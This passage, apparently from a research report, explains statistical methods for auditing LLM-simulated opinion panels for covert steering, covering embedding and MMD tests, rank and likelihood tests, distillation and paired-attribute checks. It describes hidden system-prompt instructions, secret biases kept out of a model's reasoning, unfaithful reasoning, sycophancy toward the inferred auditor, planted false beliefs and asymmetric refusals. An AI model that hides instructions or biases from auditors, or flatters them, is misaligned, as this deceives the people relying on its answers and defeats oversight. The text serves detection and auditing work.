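Replicates add little for their cost in other tasks too. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, cites a model by Žatuchin in which increasing repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. It also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-4 judged the quality of answers. At the same cost, its judgments agreed with people's 60.9 per cent of the time with six repeats, and 62.5 per cent with three repeats and a rotated order of options. The paper also notes the argument that repeated sampling can reveal rare answers that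 a single draw would miss. This could matter if a hidden instruction only occasionally affects what a citizen says.

Other factors can contribute more error than wording. In ratings of whether chatbot answers were safe, Messing found that prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5 per cent of the variance, while the choice of rating model contributed 43.8 per cent. Messing therefore recommends running a small pilot that varies everything likely to matter, then putting resources into whichever factor contributes the most variance.

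The choice of model can reverse a result. In Helm and Priebe's experiment, Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model favoured sneakers, while Qwen's model of the same size favoured boots. The effect was weak in Qwen's model, where the test detected a difference at most 20 per cent of the time, so part of the reversal may be noise. But the estimated effect also rose and fell irregularly with model size within each family. If the reference system and the audited system run on different models, that alone may explain ten positive differences.

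### Who decides which rewordings are harmless?

All these methods depend on someone judging which rewordings preserve the meaning. Acharyya and colleagues leave this to the user. Their own harmless set treats "statistician" and "biostatistician" as equivalent and includes the title "Professor", although a title might well make a person sound greater. Helm and Priebe had a language model write and check their paraphrases. Their sneaker list includes requests for running shoes and for "stylish sneakers", but a shopper could want one and not the other.

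A badly chosen rewording distorts the composite test more than the paired test. Suppose the auditor adds "Should the town make its centre car-free?" and it gets a yes share of 61 per cent in the reference system because it sounds more pleasant. Every audited share in the example would then be within one point of some reference share, and the composite test would pass them all. In the paired test, the pleasant wording would probably raise the yes share in both systems, and most of its effect would cancel out. The effect would not cancel out if the wording interacted with the steering. For example, a version that mentions exhaust fumes might strengthen the effect of a hidden instruction about clean air, so an auditor who wanted to find a large shift could choose many such versions.

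Automatic checks help only a little. Acharyya and colleagues suggest that a future test could define harmless prompts by their distance from the original, such as the number of letters changed. But replacing "close" with "open" changes only a few letters and reverses the question. Software that compares meanings is better, but it can also overestimate similarity. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), paraphrased instructions had an average similarity score of 0.93, well above a common threshold of 0.80. Human annotators rated whether the instructions required the same task, and their average score was 76 out of 100. The two scales are not directly comparable, but a score of 76 means that some paraphrases may have changed the task.

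People agree more about whether a paraphrase keeps a question's meaning when the question has a correct answer. For *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of paraphrased questions, mostly in mathematics and general knowledge, and confirmed that more than 92 per cent in each dataset were equivalent. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that kept a paraphrase only if several language models all judged it equivalent. Opinion questions have no correct answer that would expose a faulty paraphrase.

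Logically equivalent wordings can still draw different answers, as people respond differently to "allow" and "forbid". *Not forbidding isn't allowing* attributes this to indifferent respondents, who endorse neither and so say no to both questions. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported that explanation. Language models can also shift towards "no" when a question is reworded. When *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) turned neutral questions with options A and B into yes/no questions in English, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model.

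An auditor should therefore keep the answer format the same in every version. Messing requires this, and also requires the task, content, level of reasoning and scoring to stay the same. In a test on exam-style questions, for example, one of five prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the system cut off many replies. Messing excluded that prompt, and differences in wording accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance. Including it and marking the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the figure to 70 per cent.

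A more objective approach is to test the versions on people and keep those that don't change their answers. Tests on people already support treating a few kinds of edit as harmless, such as the typing errors that Tjuatja and colleagues used for this purpose. Testing new paraphrases is expensive because, when opinion is evenly divided, a three-percentage-point difference between two versions is statistically significant only if about 2,100 people answer each one.

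Most audits will have to rely on judgement, but the auditor can limit how much depends on it. The council and the operator can each strike out versions they consider loaded, provided they do so before anyone sees the answers. The auditor can also report whether the result holds without the disputed versions. In the running example, removing any four versions would leave six positive differences and a p-value of 2/64, or about 0.03.

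## How can an auditor tell that hidden instructions or the model have changed?

An auditor often has no trusted system to compare a panel with, only the panel's earlier answers. For example, if the panel's support for closing the town centre to cars rises between spring and autumn, the auditor can test whether the two sets of answers came from the same system.

How much an auditor can learn depends on their access. Anyone who can question a panel can compare its answers. Some systems also return the model's written reasoning or the probabilities of its tokens. If the companies cooperate, an auditor might also get the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and logs of configuration changes.

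### Comparing old answers with new ones

Prompt Detective is a test that needs only answers. Levin and colleagues developed it in 2025 to check whether a service was using someone else's system prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, used it to look for ideological steering. It works as follows:

1. Write questions about the topic. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five for each experiment, such as whether religious traditions should influence national laws.
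2. Ask each question several times and keep the answers as a baseline. Later, ask the same questions equally often.
3. Convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. Average the embeddings in each batch and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
5. For each question, mix the old and new answers, split them at random into two equal groups, and recalculate the similarity. Repeat this many times.
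6. Count how often a random split gives a similarity as low as the real one. If this happens in less than 5 per cent of splits, conclude that the system prompt has changed.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the embeddings of the spring answers average (0.8, 0.6) and those of the autumn answers average (0.6, 0.8). Both average vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. If only 10 of 1,000 random splits give a similarity of 0.96 or less, the p-value is 0.01 and the test reports a change, even though 0.96 seems high.

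The shuffling stays within each question because an answer about schools differs from an answer about taxes under any system prompt.

### Three experiments with altered system prompts

Kröger and Barkett simulated steering by adding text to the system prompt between the two batches. In the first experiment, the text gave the model one of 20 religious or secular worldviews, such as Catholic, Hindu or atheist. In the second, it instructed the model to sympathise, without saying so openly, with one of 20 political controversies or conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA staged the Moon landing. The questions were about general politics and never mentioned the theory.

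The third experiment used the long system prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4 and a version that Kröger and Barkett had edited to favour conservative Christian values. In all three experiments, some comparisons used the same prompt twice to measure false alarms.

| Experiment | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o-mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
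| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o-mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Edited Grok prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Overall, the test detected 444 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons. The Grok result is weaker than it looks, because all 37 changes were the same edit.

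The bigger problem is that none of the comparisons involved a harmless edit. The researchers either added an ideology to the system prompt or left it unchanged. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that the test may also react to differences that don't matter, since Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift. The test can therefore detect a change without showing whether it is ideological. If it flags the autumn panel, the operator may have added an instruction about clean air or corrected a spelling mistake.

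Kröger and Barkett suggest comparing the answers with the positions of political parties to see whether the answers have shifted ideologically. But they think existing methods for this are too expensive to run often and may miss subtle changes of emphasis.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests an unchanged panel every week at the 5 per cent level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 per cent. A threshold of 0.05/52 (about 0.001) for each test keeps the yearly risk at or below 5 per cent.

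### Testing whether two systems run the same model

A second group of tests began with customers who buy access to an open-weight model that many companies sell, and who can't see whether a company has altered it to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. It collects answers from the company and from a trusted reference, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. The reference answers can come from the original weights or from the same company at an earlier time.

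They measured the difference between the two sets with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two of the reference system's answers to a prompt, y and y′ are two of the audited system's answers to the same prompt, E is an average, and k measures how similar two answers are. If the systems differ, answers from different systems are less alike than answers from the same system, and the MMD is above zero. For long texts, Gao and colleagues use a k that counts the positions where both texts have the same token or character.

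For yes/no answers, k can be 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. In the running example, the first version of the question got 48 per cent yes in the reference system and 54 per cent in the audited one. Two reference answers agree with a probability of 0.48² + 0.52² = 0.5008, two audited answers with a probability of 0.5032, and one of each with a probability of 0.4984. The MMD is therefore 0.5008 + 0.5032 − 2 × 0.4984 = 0.0072. The auditor can shuffle the answers between the systems many times to see how often chance produces a value this large.

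With this k, the MMD always equals twice the squared difference between the yes shares. A fall from 48 to 42 per cent would also give 0.0072, so an auditor has to look at the shares to see which way the answers moved.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on models that they had altered themselves, for example by storing the weights less precisely. They had each model continue 25 passages from Wikipedia, and with an average of 10 answers per passage, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent. When a model was trained further with a single pass through 1,000 examples of computer code, the test detected the change in its Wikipedia continuations more than half the time. An auditor may therefore be able to detect that an operator has trained a model further without having to guess the subject of the training, although innocent training would leave similar traces.

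In summer 2024, the researchers audited 31 endpoints, each a Llama model served by one of nine companies. Eleven gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta released, even though the researchers accepted two versions of those weights as legitimate. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers.

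For continuous monitoring, the number of answers matters. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cut the cost to a thirtieth by using prompts for which a model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. A model gives each token a score z, and at temperature T the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is:

p₁/p₂ = exp((z₁ − z₂)/T)

When two tokens have equal scores, a low temperature makes a tiny change in the model easy to see. Each token appears half the time before the change. If an update raises the first token's score by 0.01, its share rises to only 50.2 per cent at a temperature of 1, but to 73 per cent at a temperature of 0.01.

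Chauvin and colleagues find such prompts by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping the ones that produce more than one answer. For most of the commercial models they tried, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The method is a cheap way to decide when to run a full audit, but an alarm is not evidence of steering, because the inputs have nothing to do with traffic or politics.

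### Changes that the operator did not make

A panel's answers can change even when its operator changes nothing. In 2023, political scientists had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer as participants in an American election study and rate how warmly they felt towards social groups. They ran the same prompt in April, June and July. The June ratings were close to April's, but in July the coldest ratings were much warmer and the warmest were somewhat cooler.

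OpenAI had updated the model on 25 June, and the researchers couldn't tell which part of the update was responsible for the change. A client who bought this panel in April and again in July would have concluded that Americans had become less hostile to one another.

Technical faults can also change a model's answers. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. At their peak, the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went unnoticed for weeks.

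A new release can change which questions a model answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same conversations about abortion. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 per cent of its answers to the first test question, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34 per cent of strongly liberal users. The models were talking to users rather than answering as simulated citizens, but a similar change in a simulated panel that leaves out refusals would change whose opinions are counted.

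*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) therefore separates detecting a shift from attributing it to a cause.

### Distinguishing a new prompt from a new model

The tests react differently to a new system prompt, and an auditor can use this to narrow down the cause. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to five models without altering the models. The MMD test still indicated a different model in 67 per cent of cases, and a rank-based test did so in 53 per cent.

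Wang and colleagues count these as false accusations, because an honest company may add its own system prompt. But for an auditor looking for hidden instructions, they are correct detections.

Wang and colleagues' own test uses a model's choice of tools. Many current models can call other software, for example to send an email. The researchers offer a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and record which one it picks, 50 times in each of 20 situations. They then compare the choices with those of the reference model. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, and added system prompts caused a wrong result in only 7 per cent of cases.

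An auditor could run both kinds of test on a panel. If the text has changed but the choice of tools hasn't, a new system prompt is a more likely explanation than a new model. If both have changed, the operator has probably switched models or the provider has updated the model. The system prompt may have changed at the same time, so this result doesn't rule out steering by the operator. The auditor also needs permission to send tool requests through the panel's own configuration, and the operator has no other reason to support such requests.

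### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If an instruction to favour clean air appears in a simulated shopkeeper's reasoning, that is strong evidence of a hidden instruction. But the model may have been given such an instruction even if it doesn't appear in the reasoning.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions. They made two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, then counted how often the decision changed and checked whether the model's reasoning gave the attribute as a reason.

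Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, across 2,500 applications. When the decision changed, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4 per cent of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the debts as a decisive obstacle in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

To decide whether an attribute has a real effect, Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, which looks only at pairs where the decision changed. Suppose an auditor adds a sentence about caring for nature to 1,000 personas, and 60 residents change from no to yes while 30 change from yes to no. Chance should produce about as many changes in each direction. The test statistic is:

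(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time. The auditor should still test several wordings of the sentence, because 1,000 residents who all receive the same sentence are not 1,000 independent observations.

Arcuschin and colleagues also tried the method on biases they had put into the system prompt of Gemma 3 27B. In 40 cases the bias was secret, meaning the model was supposed to leave it out of its reasoning. The method found 34 of these and identified the direction correctly every time. It missed the other six because the software that checked the reasoning wrongly counted ordinary financial terms as mentions of the bias. The method is more useful to an auditor than a test that only reports a change, since it identifies what moved the decision and in which direction. However, it can find only the attributes that a person or another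 model has proposed for testing.

### What token probabilities and weights add

If an operator says that its panel runs on a particular open-weight model, the auditor can run that model and check how typical the panel's answers are of it. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take one answer to each question from the audited system and 100 from a local copy of the model. They score each answer by where its tokens rank in the local model's list of likely next tokens, then see where the audited answer's score falls among the 100 local scores.

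If the two systems are the same, the audited answer is equally likely to fall at any position in the order. Over 100 questions, the positions should be spread evenly. If they bunch at one end, the systems differ.

The researchers compared the rank test with the MMD test on hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules. Averaged over all shares of affected answers, from none to all, the rank test's power was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for the MMD test. The rank test was also less affected by a trivial formatting difference. One company left out the space at the start of each answer, and the MMD test reported a difference every time. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test reported a difference in only 21 per cent of trials.

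The rank test needs only text from the audited system, but the auditor also needs token probabilities from a genuine local copy of the model. The test therefore can't be used on a panel that runs on a closed model such as GPT or Claude unless the provider helps.

A likelihood-tail test from October 2026 has similar requirements: text from the audited system and the weights of the model that the company claims to use. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed it for companies that send only some requests to a cheaper model. The test measures how surprising each answer is to the claimed model:

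z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The surprise of an answer is the sum of the negative log probabilities of its tokens. The test first adjusts the temperature until the z scores centre on zero, which removes differences that affect all answers alike. It then counts the answers with a z score above 3. To set the limit for this count, the researchers ran the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including one with a default system prompt. The null hypothesis is therefore composite, meaning it covers a range of legitimate configurations rather than a single one.

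The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent on 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute model wrote 10 per cent of the answers, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But it almost never detected one substitute, an older release of the same model, when the answers were long. One company disclosed in its documentation that it added its own system prompt to an endpoint. The test flagged that endpoint in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones.

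Counting unusual answers might also help when only 8 per cent of a panel's persona prompts contain an instruction, since most of the answers would look normal. Mei and colleagues didn't test this, and a simulated resident who favours clean air may not write anything to which the model gives a low probability.

### Biases that ordinary answers do not show

Some biases are hard to find in a model's text. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) created models with a hidden preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta that rarely showed in answers on other subjects. An automated auditor that wasn't told what to look for identified the owl preference in 37 per cent of its sessions and the Fanta preference in 33 per cent.

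The researchers then used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's token probabilities. They attached a small set of adjustable numbers to the original, unbiased model and trained only those numbers to imitate the suspect model on 5,000 unrelated instructions. There were about 4 million of these numbers, compared with 3 billion in the model, too few to reproduce every difference between the original and suspect models. They mainly learned the strongest consistent difference, which was the preference.

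The preference then appeared openly in the text. The same automated auditor now identified the owl preference in 70 per cent of sessions and the Fanta preference in 100 per cent. Larger add-ons and full copies also learned the preference, but they reproduced the suspect model's tendency not to show it. In the suspect model with the owl preference, the eight strongest components of the difference from the original model contained 86 per cent of the bias but only 51 per cent of the total difference. This helps explain why a small add-on works better.

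With a second family of models, the detection rates rose from 12 to 40 per cent for owls and from 8 to 47 per cent for Fanta. Talaei and colleagues have not yet tested political framing, which may be spread more widely across a model's behaviour and so harder to concentrate. The method requires the suspect model's token probabilities and the original model it was made from, and an outside auditor of a commercial panel will rarely have both.

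### Checking the logs against the answers

Logs can record facts that statistical tests can't detect, such as who added a sentence to the system prompt and when. Companies have some good reasons to keep their prompts private. *AISPA* mentions protection against attacks and competitors who might copy the design. An auditor could respect these reasons by reading the prompts in confidence and publishing only the conclusions.

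The auditor should also check that the logged prompt is the one in use. Prompt Detective was originally designed to compare a service with a known prompt in this way. The auditor can run the logged configuration separately, put the same questions to it and to the live panel, and test whether the answers differ. If they do, the log may be incomplete, or the provider may have added instructions the operator has never seen. If they don't, the log is more credible but still unproven, because the test might have missed a small difference.

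### When the reference has the same bias

A comparison over time reveals only what has changed. Suppose that, without interference, 52 per cent of a panel would support closing the centre to cars, and that a hidden instruction adds 6 points. If the operator added the instruction before the spring panel and kept it, both panels give 58 per cent, and the test correctly reports no change. Kröger and Barkett's method treats the first batch of answers as normal behaviour, so it can't detect steering that was already there.

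Comparing the panel with another model doesn't necessarily solve this problem. The auditor then measures:

difference = steering + (lean of the audited model − lean of the reference model)

If both models lean the same way, comparing them won't reveal the lean. This can easily happen, as all nine models in the study of Kamala Harris's favourability overestimated it. If the models lean differently, a panel that nobody has steered can look steered. Even the official weights only let an auditor check whether a company serves the model it claims to serve, not whether that model is neutral.

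A plain question without a persona or system prompt isn't a neutral baseline either. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that models infer who is asking and adjust their answers. When asked which answer the person behind the standard audit prompt wanted, the models chose the option associated with Democrats 75 per cent of the time. Describing the asker as conservative removed the models' apparent left-wing lean and in several cases reversed it, while describing the asker as progressive changed almost nothing. An auditor can still repeat the same plain question at different times to look for a change, but shouldn't treat any of the results as the model's true position.

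An auditor can change one attribute at a time, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, without an earlier baseline or a second model. This test can show that mentioning nature moves a panel's answers by several points, but not whether a hidden instruction or the model's training is the cause, because the auditor has no version of the panel without the instruction.

A survey of real residents would give the auditor a reference that doesn't depend on any model's training. But the unsteered panel that Morris and colleagues built missed survey results by more than six points on average, so a six-point gap would not be unusual. The auditor could recognise steering from such a gap only by knowing how far, and in which direction, the same configuration misses on similar questions that nobody had a reason to steer.

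## Which patterns separate steering from fragility?

Steering, a harmless rewording and a new model can all raise support for closing the town centre to cars by six points. But they may affect different wordings, topics and residents, so an auditor can look at where the six points came from. Five patterns might help:

| Pattern | What steering predicts | What fragility predicts | Innocent cause that looks like steering |
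|---|---|---|---|
| Constant direction | Every wording moves the same way | Some wordings rise, others fall | A new model with a different lean |
| One topic | Traffic questions move, control questions don't | Any topic can move | A new model whose lean varies by topic |
| Reversed options | The shift survives | The shift shrinks or changes sign | A new model with a different lean |
| Opposed personas | Cyclists and drivers move the same way | Different personas move differently | A greater readiness to agree |
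| Low sensitivity | Answers on traffic hardly respond to changes in the prompt | Answers respond a lot | A model that barely varies on any topic |

Steering can also happen without producing these patterns, so their absence doesn't clear an operator.

### The same direction in every wording

In the running example, the audited system had a higher yes share than the reference for all ten versions of the question, so sensitivity to the question's wording is a poor explanation. But all ten versions use the same system prompt and personas, so one harmless edit to either, such as turning the personas from sentences into lists, could cause all ten differences. The auditor can test this by making several such edits in the reference configuration. If some raise the yes share, others lower it and none moves it by six points, a harmless edit is an unlikely cause.

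Selection among wordings leaves a different pattern. If an operator tried twenty wordings and published the most favourable one, the yes share will be unusually high for that wording only. To check for this, an auditor can write nine more versions of the question and run all ten. If the operator chose its wording without looking at results, that wording will get the highest yes share about one time in ten. The chance of this happening on three unrelated questions is 1 in 1,000. This calculation holds only if the auditor's versions are as natural as the operator's, but the auditor doesn't need a record of the discarded wordings.

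Arguing with the simulated residents might show whether a constant push in their answers comes from a prompt or from training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, either with a persuasive system prompt or by training the model further on 40,000 synthetic documents. Both methods led the model to use the false facts in related tasks. When a second model argued against the facts for four turns, the prompted model often abandoned them, while the trained model mostly kept them unless they were obviously absurd.

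*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to believe facts supplied in the system prompt. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting but still collapsed under counterargument. An auditor could therefore challenge the model's answers and check whether the six-point difference disappears. However, the evidence concerns facts, and there is no correct opinion about car-free centres for a model to return to. The effect of a harmless system prompt might also disappear as easily as that of a biased one.

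### Control questions

A control question is one that the suspected steering should not affect. If scores rise by six points on traffic questions and by one point on control questions about library hours and school meals, the auditor can treat one point as general drift, which leaves five to explain.

Controls should start with yes shares close to that of the suspect question, because the same push changes a share less when it is near 0 or 100 per cent. A push of 0.24 on the logit scale raises a yes share from 52 to 58 per cent, but raises a share of 97 per cent to only 97.6. A panel could therefore pass a control question that nearly everyone answers the same way, even if the steering affected every topic.

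Questions with obvious answers can serve as controls. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) had nine models answer as men or as women and rate how harmful various claims were to specific groups on a six-point scale. Some claims were harmless and plainly true or false, such as "A circle is round." Simulated men and women should rate these alike, but seven of the nine models produced a statistically significant gap, ranging from about 0.1 points for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini to 0.72 for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nobody had steered these models, so an auditor can't assume that an unsteered panel will show no gap on control questions.

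Steering can also shift answers to the control questions. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. All the answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose, but one set leaned right and another left. Each model then shifted in the direction of its training answers on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday subjects such as holidays and food. Answers to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing barely changed. When the researchers instead put five of the training examples into the original model's system prompt, its answers shifted in the same direction, but much less.

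An operator who trained a model to favour car-free centres might therefore also shift its answers on school discipline. An auditor who used school discipline as a control topic would then wrongly conclude that the shift was general drift. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) measures this spread by training a model to lean one way on one topic, then subtracting the original model's bias score on another topic from the trained model's. An auditor with access to the model could run this test with traffic as the trained topic before choosing controls.

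The best set of controls includes questions that range from closely related to the suspect one to unrelated. Questions about bus lanes and parking charges are closely related. A ban on wood-burning stoves has nothing to do with traffic, but a hidden instruction about clean air would probably shift answers about it. Jigsaw puzzles are unrelated to both traffic and clean air. If answers about stoves shift and answers about parking charges don't, the instruction may be about clean air rather than traffic.

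If answers change on traffic and on no other topic, the cause may still be something other than steering. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models as survey respondents, cites earlier work in which models' bias on World Values Survey questions varied by topic. Two models could therefore give similar answers about libraries and different ones about cars, even if neither was steered.

### Reversing the question

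The auditor can list "no" before "yes" to find out whether the rise in "yes" answers depends on the order of the options. If the rise appears only when "yes" comes last, the cause is a preference for the last option. The operator may still have chosen that order for its effect.

Reversing the question itself is more informative. Suppose yes answers to "Should the town close its centre to cars?" rise by six points. The auditor also asks both systems "Should the town keep its centre open to cars?" If yes answers to this question fall, the shift favours closing the centre. If they rise too, the model has become more likely to answer yes whichever way the question is worded.

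The auditor can separate the two effects by adapting a method from psychology:

policy shift = (change for closing − change for keeping open) / 2

agreement shift = (change for closing + change for keeping open) / 2

| Change in yes to closing | Change in yes to keeping open | Policy shift | Agreement shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| +6 | +6 | 0 | 6 |
| +6 | +2 | 2 | 4 |

In the last row, only two of the six points favour closing the centre.

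Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied the same half-difference and half-sum to answers from 56 models and 20,993 people on a 300-item personality questionnaire. Among people, agreement with items like "I worry about things" had a correlation of −0.82 with agreement with items like "I keep my cool". Among models the correlation was +0.68, meaning that models that agreed with one kind of item tended to agree with the other. A tendency to choose one end of the scale accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models on the five traits measured, compared with 9 to 16 per cent among people.

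The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones, but still more biased than the average person. All the models answered without a persona, so the figures may not apply to a panel. But they give an auditor good reason to suspect agreement bias first when the share of yes answers shifts after a change of model. The share could rise or fall, since some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing.

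*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* uses a mismatched comparison to conclude that models answering in English prefer "no" even when "no" means agreement, a result that seems to complicate the check. In answer to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", "no" means "valid", but the paper compares the number of "no" answers with how often the model chose "void" in a neutral version of the question.

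Comparing the matching answers in the paper's own counts gives a different result. Given two neutral options, GPT-4o chose the first 62.7 per cent of the time. When asked whether it agreed with that option, it said yes 41.8 per cent of the time, 21 points less. When asked whether it disagreed, it said yes 56.5 per cent of the time, 19 points more than it had chosen the second option. Half the difference between these two changes is a 20-point shift away from the first option, while half their sum is only a 1-point shift towards "no". For the other four models, half the sum is a shift of 10 to 15 points towards "yes".

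These questions were about legal texts, not opinions, but they show that reversing a question can by itself change the answer a lot. Comparing two systems on the same wording should cancel much of this effect, unless they run on different models that react differently to the reversal. Using several reversed pairs, each worded differently, would reduce that risk.

A shift in agreement doesn't rule out steering by the operator either. A council usually asks about its own policy proposals, so an instruction that residents tend to trust the council would raise the share of yes answers for almost any of them. The formula would count the whole effect as agreement.

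### Mirrored political prompts

A question with no simple reversal may still have a counterpart on the other side of a dispute. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 50 pairs of such counterparts, such as socialism and capitalism, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They asked each model to argue for and against both subjects in a pair, using the same prompts. In one example, GPT-5.5 listed Christianity's harms at length but declined to write what it called a blanket attack on Islam, and offered a more qualified critique instead.

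The researchers used GPT-5.5 to score the answers in two ways. Sentiment consistency measures whether the two answers in a pair use similar rhetoric, without extra caveats or moralising for one side. Helpfulness consistency measures whether the answers do what the user asked. Higher scores are better:

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
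| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Either score can mislead by itself. A model that hedges on everything scores high on sentiment consistency because it treats both sides alike, but it helps nobody. Helpfulness consistency can also be high when a model enthusiastically adopts whatever view the prompt suggests, even though each answer is slanted. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models a system prompt Anthropic wrote to make them even-handed, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness consistency fell by about the same amount. An auditor who looked at only one score would have seen either a large improvement or a large decline.

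The scores are of limited use for detecting steering because they don't show which side a model favours. A pair gets the same sentiment score whether the slant favours the left or the right. Helpfulness consistency averages individual answers, so a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other gets the same 50 per cent as a model that half-helps both. An auditor should score each side separately and subtract one score from the other.

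The low scores also show how much asymmetry an auditor should expect in ordinary models. Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4.3, from the same company, differ by 22 points on sentiment. An operator who switched between them could change how a panel treats political subjects without editing a prompt. The pairs come mostly from American politics, so a town council would need its own pairs, such as spending on cycle lanes versus spending on car parks.

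### Residents who should disagree

A hidden sentence in the system prompt reaches every simulated resident, so it may shift answers in the same direction for a student who cycles and a shopkeeper who drives. Harmless rewording might shift their answers in different directions.

As with control questions, the auditor should compare the groups on the logit scale, because the same push moves undecided residents by more percentage points than decided ones. A strong instruction in only some of the persona prompts produces a different pattern, in which a few residents move a long way and the rest stay where they were.

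An ordinary persona prompt can also shift opposed groups' answers in the same direction. Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer a political questionnaire as a Democrat and as a Republican, and told it to keep its political identity out of its reasoning. It agreed with the statements 14.5 percentage points more often as a Democrat, and 23.4 points more often as a Republican, than it did without a persona. Playing a character seems to have made the model more inclined to agree. To rule this out, an auditor can ask each group the reversed question separately. An agreement effect would raise the share of yes answers in both groups, on both the original and the reversed question.

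### An average outside its groups

A panel's overall figure must also fit the figures for its groups. If 48 per cent of men and 56 per cent of women want to close the centre, the overall figure can't be 58 per cent. Neumann and colleagues turned this rule into two tests. They asked each model for the opinions of men, of women and of an average person, then solved for q, the share of men that the average implies:

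average = q × men + (1 − q) × women

The weak test requires q to lie between 0 and 1 for a set proportion of claims. The strong test requires a single value of q to fit every claim within a topic, because the mix of men and women in a population is the same for every claim.

Most of the 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt failed the tests, which covered divisive topics such as abortion and immigration. Only 12 passed the weak test when it required 80 per cent of claims to fit, and only 2 passed when it required 90 per cent. Under the strong test, 19 had a workable q. Asking a model for an average person's view therefore often gives an impossible result without any steering, so a failure is very weak evidence that an operator steered the model.

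The check is more useful for a panel that calculates its overall figure from individual citizens. That figure must then lie between the lowest and highest group figures, so one outside that range means somebody made a mistake or adjusted the result.

A figure inside the range can be suspicious too. If men are at 48 per cent, women at 56 and the total at 54, then q = 0.25, which would mean that only a quarter of the panel are men. If other questions in the same survey give q = 0.5, the auditor should check the weights used for this one. This check works only when the groups' figures are far enough apart. If they differ by one point, rounding the total by half a point changes q by 0.5.

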